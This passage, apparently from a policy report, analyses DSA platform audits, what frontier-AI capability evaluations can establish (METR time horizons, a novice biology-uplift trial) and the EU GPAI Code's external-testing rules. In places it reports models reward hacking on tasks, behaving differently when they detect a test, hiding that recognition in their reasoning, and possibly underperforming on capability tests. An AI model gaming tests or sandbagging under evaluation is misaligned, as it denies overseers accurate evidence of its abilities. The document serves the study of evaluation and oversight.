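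An audit can miss a breach that is easy to find. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve users' choice of this version. An auditor could have found the problem in minutes with a phone and a test account, but EY did not mention it. Holznagel suspects that this was because EY had never worked out what a real choice would require.

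Holznagel saw few signs of such testing. EY inspected "a submission" through Facebook's reporting tool and confirmed that an automatic receipt arrived, but did not report which screens or kinds of complaint it tried. Auditors also did not seem to run large trials, such as filing many complaints and counting how many Facebook handled properly, although evaluators had done this under an earlier German law on illegal content.

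Auditors were most cautious about algorithms. In its first-cycle audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. EY repeated the disclaimer in the 2025 audit of Google Play. Its reasons were that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and can carry their programmers' biases.

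Despite the disclaimer, EY did examine parts of Google Play's algorithms when it needed evidence about a particular duty, and in the YouTube audit it compared the recommender system's documentation and code with YouTube's public statements. EY can fairly argue that its opinion covers compliance, not software quality. That boundary is sensible for a disclosure duty but much harder to defend for Articles 34 and 35, because the design of a recommender system is itself one of the main possible sources of risk. Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag and points out that if an algorithm may not work as intended, that is a reason to test it.

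### Withheld conclusions and the case of X

Auditors also withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. In the first cycle, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. Both lists included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk and to protect minors. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases.

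The firms' stated reason is that the Commission may hold information the auditor has not seen, and that this information could change the conclusion. BDO added that it did not know what criteria the Commission was applying, so it could not identify all the risks or design suitable procedures. Albert thinks another, unstated reason is that an auditor whose opinion later conflicts with a Commission decision could face legal or professional trouble.

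The argument about evidence has some force, because auditors should not claim confidence they lack. But EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it had the evidence that auditors usually work from. If secret criteria were the obstacle, they would also affect audits of platforms that are not under investigation, since Articles 34 and 35 mean the same for all platforms. Yet the same firms gave those platforms positive conclusions. Holznagel finds no provision in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty under investigation. He also thinks that an investigation should count as an outside indication of risk, and so as grounds for "reasonable doubts". In his view, the investigations should have led auditors to do more tests instead of stopping work.

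One first-cycle auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions during an investigation. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk. FTI completed its audit of X on 27 August 2024 (X, *Audit Implementation Report*, 2024) and gave negative conclusions on parts of Articles 34 and 35. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X for listing its policy of leaving more borderline posts online while limiting their reach only as a safeguard. It expected X to consider whether the policy might also create risk.

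X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, which Article 37 allows if a company gives reasons. It cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the law means, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry advice. Of the first 19 companies, only AliExpress also changed auditors between the two cycles.

BDO withheld conclusions on 10 of the 75 duties it counted for X, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. For another 14, X reported that no relevant event had occurred, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures. Those 14 included the duty to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. BDO rated the remaining 51 "positive" or "positive with comments".

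BDO found no breaches but gave X a negative overall opinion, explaining that it would have been "positive with comments" if 10 conclusions had not been missing. This seems inconsistent with the regulation, which requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion. EY's clients Facebook and Instagram also had missing conclusions, but they received no overall opinion. X therefore has two negative opinions in a row, although only the first auditor found breaches.

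Albert infers that X chose BDO because it expected BDO to withhold judgement. The timing is consistent with this, but the law permits a change of auditor, and some other EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors. On 5 December 2025, three months after BDO's audit, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. KPMG notes that one fault was an advertising archive that lacked essential data and was hard to access. The duties on that archive were among the 10 on which BDO had reached no conclusion, so readers could not learn from the audit whether X had met them. The Commission had not yet decided on X's systemic risks, so there was no official ruling against which to check FTI's criticism.

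### What the public learned

The audits disclosed information that platforms had previously kept private, including some of their working definitions. Facebook takes "timely" handling of a user's complaint to mean within 72 hours. It had no equivalent definition for reports from trusted flaggers, the expert bodies whose reports must get priority. A user counts as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this policy surprisingly lenient. EY did not challenge it, but now that it is public, regulators and campaigners can.

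Auditors also found many ordinary breaches that companies can act on. KPMG's summary of the second cycle includes platforms that required people to log in before reporting illegal content, sent decisions late or without explaining how to appeal, and left required figures out of their transparency reports. One platform received a negative conclusion over endless scrolling and time-limited offers that could manipulate users.

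Whether the audits led to lasting improvement is less certain. Negative conclusions on the duty to explain restrictions properly to users fell from 26% to 5% between the cycles, but they rose from 15% to 43% on notifying people of the outcome of their reports and from zero to 23% on giving priority to trusted flaggers. The mix of platforms changed between the cycles, and some auditors may have become stricter. KPMG itself found limited evidence that the platforms' quick fixes would last.

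### Opinions on open-ended duties

KPMG's second-cycle figures let readers compare a fairly precise duty with the two main duties on systemic risk. Because of rounding, one row does not add up to 100%.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
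| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Platforms probably got better audit results on managing systemic risk than on sending notifications because an auditor can prove that a notification was late, whereas no agreed standard exists for how much systemic risk is too much. It is possible, but less likely, that platforms are actually better at managing risks to society. Auditors tended to approve with comments or reach no conclusion when a duty was open-ended. Platforms sometimes did well on precise duties too. For example, 87% received a positive conclusion without comments on their duty to keep the documents behind their risk assessments.

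Auditors also tended to replace open questions with narrower ones about procedure. Platforms have to assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. In the first cycle, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment. None of them said whether a particular feature should have had one, which would have required deciding what counts as critical. Even FTI's criticism of X was mainly about gaps in X's analysis, and FTI did not measure how much harm X's recommendations cause.

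This probably explains why readers came to different views of the second cycle. KPMG concluded that the platforms' frameworks for assessing risk had matured and were better structured than a year earlier. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, examined what the platforms had written about elections and public debate, and found no substantive change in how they understood or addressed those risks. Both can be right, since a company can document its process much better and still reach the same weak conclusions.

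An audit against a loosely worded rule can still be useful if someone turns the wording into criteria. The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in "clear, plain, intelligible" language. FTI applied specific readability tests to X's terms and published the benchmark, so another auditor could repeat the work or argue for a different test. Doing the same for systemic risk would be much harder, because no comparable score exists for damage to public debate.

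Regulators can also supply the criteria. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their practices with them in the third cycle. Pornhub still refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push users towards less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, as it had the year before, when the guidelines were not yet a common benchmark. More cautious auditors can now rely on the guidelines to reach the same conclusion. However, the guidelines appeared almost two years after the first audited period began, and a frontier AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

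## What can a capability evaluation establish about a model?

The auditors of online platforms rarely tested the systems they gave opinions on. External evaluators' work is almost entirely testing, so they can learn things about a model that they couldn't learn from minutes or logs. How much they can conclude depends on the result, because a model's success on a test and its failure are not equally good evidence.

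### From a threat to a finding

Suppose Tarn asks an evaluator whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the evaluator asks biologists where novices usually get stuck and writes tasks about that stage of the laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. If the biologists are wrong about where novices fail, the score is weak evidence of whether the model could help one make a weapon. Cybersecurity tests can have the same weakness. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The Forum wants reviewers to ask whether this measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

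The next step is elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this for software tasks. They connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They try out scaffolds on a small practice set and fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. They then run the real test on a separate, larger set, with six runs of each task and about 1,000 runs in total. If they used the same tasks for both, they could tune the setup to the test and get a score that the model would not reach on new tasks. The evaluator still has to decide when to stop trying, without a rule for determining whether the model could do better.

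Even when a computer can check the answers, a model sometimes earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for this automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before finalizing the scores. They also check whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes.

Deciding whether a result crosses a threshold can take as much judgement as writing the tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic's August 2026 report said about the risks of automating AI research. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Access to a private version of the report and a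 good deal of other internal data had not settled the question.

A capability score is not enough to infer risk, because it does not measure who can use an ability, how well the safeguards work or what other obstacles remain.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but failure shows only that the evaluator's setup and the amount of effort spent did not get the model to succeed.

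Repeating a task reduces the chance of missing something a model can do, but doesn't eliminate it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who tried each task once would have recorded failures on some tasks that the model can sometimes do. Even with six runs, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all of them more often than not. Such a model would be useless for most office work but might be good enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

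Successes also need checking, because the answer may have been in the model's training data, and solving a task about one bottleneck does not prove that the model could get a novice through a whole project. But an evaluator can investigate a suspicious success by examining the run. To remove all doubt about a failure, the evaluator would have to rule out every better method of eliciting the capability, including those nobody has invented. This is a problem for developers, who usually need the negative finding to release a model. The most the evaluator can do is report the failure along with the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget for each attempt.

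### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to misbehave and whether its safeguards hold are separate questions that need different tests.

The evaluator measures capability on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and tests safeguards on the public version. If Tarn's public model refuses every question about pathogens, the evaluator has learned about its safeguards but not about what a thief could do with an unfiltered copy.

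A test of tendency gives the model an opportunity to deceive a user, cheat on a task or evade monitoring, and the evaluator records whether it does. These tests are the least settled of the three. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the model to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it.

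### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, is a capability test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

To find out how long most of the tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human time in hours and *p* is the model's chance of success, the curve has the form

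ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*. At an 80% chance the left side is about 1.39 and the horizon is shorter. If *b* were 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of only two.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),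 models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis treating the human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

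The improvement a model needs to multiply its time horizon by ten depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

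The November figures suggest that the best public models can do self-contained software work that would take a skilled person several days, though not reliably, and that this ability is growing fast. They don't establish that the models can do every 27-hour job. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

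Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and company work is a different mix of tasks, so this is weak evidence against METR's measurements but better evidence against using them to forecast what a model will do in an ordinary workplace.

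A long horizon is a good reason to test a model for specific threats, such as cyberattacks or evading human control, but it does not show that the model can carry them out. A model with a short horizon could still be dangerous, because a person could supply the judgement it lacks.

### A trial with 153 novices

A time horizon describes a model working alone, but a major worry with biological weapons is a person who gets help from a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such help in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading AI models, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, without protocols or a teacher, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making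 a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

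Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. The AI group also got further through the work and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The main comparison had low statistical power because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled a novice's odds of finishing.

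The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, since mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It also suggests that benchmarks can overstate danger. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

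The result does not establish that the models were safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and nobody had specialised biology tools. More skilled users might have got much more help, and developers have since replaced those models several times. The trial could also understate the difficulty of a real project, since participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the steps. It did not test how well the public products' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, worked, because the researchers used models without them.

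METR has piloted a quicker design, in which researchers randomly assign people to an older or a newer model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An evaluator could repeat such a test for each new model. It measures how much more a new model helps than an older one, but not how much it helps compared with no AI.

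### What makes a finding unreliable

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. In the biology trial, the novices had to do the eliciting themselves, which was realistic but probably left some of the models' ability unused. Even expert testers can miss capabilities, because small changes in wording sometimes have surprisingly large effects, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Evaluators can make a low score more convincing by spending more time and money or by inviting a second team to try its own methods, but they cannot prove that the model has no further ability.

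Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same but varied whom the model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, though models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. A model that can recognise a capability test might also underperform on it, and its low score would look the same as one caused by inability.

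Researchers disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. That objection seems serious for catastrophic risks, since the first example in ordinary use could be the catastrophe itself. Evaluators probably need both to sample ordinary use and to run deliberate tests.

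A third problem is that tasks become too easy. When a model solves nearly all of them, the test cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Most of the tasks behind METR's original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By then Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The harder tasks of November are the obvious remedy, but long tasks are scarce, and evaluators more often have to estimate how long they take people than measure it. If horizons keep growing at the current pace, a set of tasks that can measure horizons up to twice today's will be too easy in less than four months.

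Evaluators also have little time before release. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and it skips some models because its capacity is limited. Its list of recent models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A trial with people takes far longer. The biology study ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Evaluators can save time by starting with an early version of a model, but then their finding applies to that version, and the developer may keep training the model before launch.

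### What the evaluator gets to see

More access makes some of these problems easier to solve. An evaluator may see only a model's outputs, or may also see its reasoning and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Deeper access includes the developer's staff and records.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Running tasks and attacking safeguards, much as a customer could | Whether a refusal or failure hides an ability |
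| Reasoning and weights | Reading the model's intermediate steps, retraining it not to refuse, and studying its internal workings | Whether the written reasoning is complete, and how the company uses the model |
| Staff and records | Checking internal tests and logs, and asking how staff train, use and monitor models | Whether the company has shown everything relevant |

For METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

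METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Evaluators interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, as well as the scores of unreleased models, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Tests of public models alone could not have supported this conclusion, because part of the evidence concerned models that only Anthropic's staff could use.

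Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Deeper access gave METR better evidence for its conclusion, but left readers less able to check that evidence.

Records are of limited use without people to explain them. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors most need to talk to staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since evaluators who share an office and socialise with the staff may become reluctant to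 criticise them. Rotating the evaluators might reduce that risk, but each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

### Can outsiders repeat the result?

Outsiders can repeat an evaluation's calculations more easily than its other parts. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so others can check how much its time-horizon estimates depend on statistical choices. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might distort the estimated doubling time, and asked METR for the data needed to check.

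Running the test again is much harder. Evaluators keep some tasks secret because a developer might otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its correct answers would then be weak evidence of capability. An outsider also needs the same model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often difficult to obtain. The biology trial would be even harder to repeat, because Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as developers released them, so the AI help available changed during the eight weeks. They did register their main outcome and analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, so readers can check that they did not choose the main outcome to suit the results.

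A second evaluator can write new tasks to test for the same threat. If two teams using different tasks find the same dangerous ability, the finding is unlikely to be explained by a leaked answer or a quirk of one test. If they disagree, the reason may be hard to identify because no technical standard makes their methods comparable. Laboratory accreditation could confirm that each team followed its stated method, but not that the tasks represented the threat.

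Evaluators can keep their tasks secret and still have their results checked if they share the tasks in confidence with a second team and the developer preserves the tested version of the model. A regulator could then order a repeat of the test, much as it can give an auditor's file to another firm, but the repeat would cover only the preserved version.

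## What outside checks does the EU require of general-purpose AI models?

The EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose AI models to hire an auditor, although the DSA requires large platforms to do so. Outside checks come mainly from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code), which developers can choose to sign to show they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release, with two exceptions. They also write detailed reports for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, but no outsider has to confirm that the reports are true.

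### Which models count, and what the Act requires

The rules sort models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. According to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video.

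A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, sometimes after a warning from a panel of scientists. This power matters because a developer with a more efficient training method could produce a very capable model with less compute.

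Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
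- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, names no outside evaluator or auditor, so a developer could argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

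A developer may rely on the Code to show that it meets these duties, but this is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a European harmonised standard, once published, will give developers a legal presumption that they comply. A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### The rule on external evaluation

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and only its safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. An appendix to that chapter requires a signatory to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to the signatory's own staff. The tests must cover each systemic risk the developer has identified, and these always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear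 weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The rule applies whenever a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. Signatories must do this before placing a model on the market, and again if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They must also normally update the assessment of their most capable models every six months, but they don't have to repeat parts that are still appropriate.

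#### The exception for similarly safe models

A developer can skip the external test for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin.
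- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Neither route requires an outsider to have tested the reference model. Tarn could therefore release a model without an external biology test because it resembles an older model that never had one.

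The exception makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is less convincing for a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, if Tarn compares each one only with its predecessor. The text does not clearly forbid such comparisons. The exception also depends on low benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence than high ones, and Tarn's own staff can run the benchmarks.

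#### The exception for a failed search

The second exception covers a developer that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then release the model without an external test, but it must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give this uncertainty.

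The condition is a failure to appoint an evaluator, which can happen even when evaluators are available. Tarn might find two good teams but appoint neither because its confidentiality terms are too strict. The AI Office would then have to judge whether Tarn had made a serious effort.

#### Qualifications and independence

External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they assess, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it. For evaluation teams in general, the Code lists signs of expertise such as a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used test. The developer chooses the external evaluator and explains the choice to the AI Office, and no public body certifies evaluators.

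An independent evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The Code does not define when a fee creates financial dependence. A team that earns most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify as independent, while a university laboratory paid once for a short project might.

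#### Access

Samwald and colleagues require "adequate" access for external evaluators, on the same terms as for internal teams. Where appropriate, this includes:

- the model's written reasoning and internal calculations
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help.

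This is far more than the ordinary customer access that most outside evaluators had at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests. That would probably be long enough to measure a time horizon, but not to run a laboratory trial like the study of novices. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which helps evaluators keep their test tasks secret.

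After release, a separate rule requires the signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules on safety, user data and disclosure. It normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. A developer that found nobody to test a model before launch could therefore still face outside scrutiny afterwards.

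### How the rule changed between drafts

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included independent external assessment among its 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. This draft already exempted models from the assessment if developers could show they were sufficiently safe.

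The final chapter has only ten commitments, and the rule on outsiders is now in an appendix on model evaluation. The rule still applies to signatories, but it is narrower: the third draft provided for external assessments of systemic risk, which included model tests, and the final version requires only the tests. An outsider doing the broader assessment might also have examined how the developer reasoned from test results to a decision to release.

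The drafters also abandoned key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for each commitment. Some of these could have given an auditor ready-made criteria.

The introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains the revisions only as a response to feedback from stakeholders. Judging by the exceptions, the drafters probably made the revisions because they doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators and did not want developers to pay for a new external test of every minor model.

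### What developers must document

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it | Must an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation form | Technical facts about the model, its training and its testing | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model receive the information they need | No |
| Safety framework | Risk thresholds, planned safeguards and who is responsible | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of internal approval | No |
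| Model report | Reasons for accepting the risks, test methods and results, safeguards, and external reports | AI Office, normally by the day of release | No |

The form is part of the transparency chapter, and the European Commission describes it as a convenient way to record what Article 53 requires. The framework and the model report come from the safety chapter. Signatories publish summaries of them only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details.

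The model report sent to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It describes what access external evaluators had and whether their input affected the decision to release. It also includes any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over their publication. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer must justify using one of the exceptions. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

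The public summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so customers may never learn that Tarn skipped an external test, though the AI Office would know.

At least once a year, each signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether its staff followed it, and must list any breaches. These are the adequacy and compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, but here the signatory may do both itself.

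The Code also requires internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance to the board, or a similar independent body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for this measure, which it considers the most in need of clarification. Even if Tarn hired an auditor to meet this requirement, the auditor's opinion would go to the board and not necessarily to the public. Signatories need outside security reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate.

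### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

| | DSA | AI Act and GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | At least 45 million average monthly EU users, and designation | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation |
| Frequency | At least once a year | Before release and after material changes, unless an exception applies |
| Subject | Whether the company met its duties | What the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work |
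| Product | An audit opinion with reasonable assurance | Test findings |
| Publication | The company publishes the audit report | Evaluators control publication of their findings; the developer may publish only a summary |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

External evaluation is a voluntary commitment by developers, unlike the DSA audit, which is a legal duty. A signatory that breaks this commitment does not automatically face a fine, because it may be able to show that it met Article 55 in another way.

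OpenAI will soon be subject to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT's designation under the DSA rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They consider it unsettled whether the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), Uuk summarises an analysis by the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who argues that neither law can replace the other. The DSA covers risks from ChatGPT's design and use but does not regulate how developers train models. OpenAI's documents under the AI Act could inform its DSA risk assessment, and Böswald wants the two enforcement teams to connect their work.

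Some harms may not clearly fall under either law. The Next Web gives the example of a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot. Such dependence is not a systemic risk in the AI Act's sense, nor clearly a risk of a search engine.

### What signatories have disclosed

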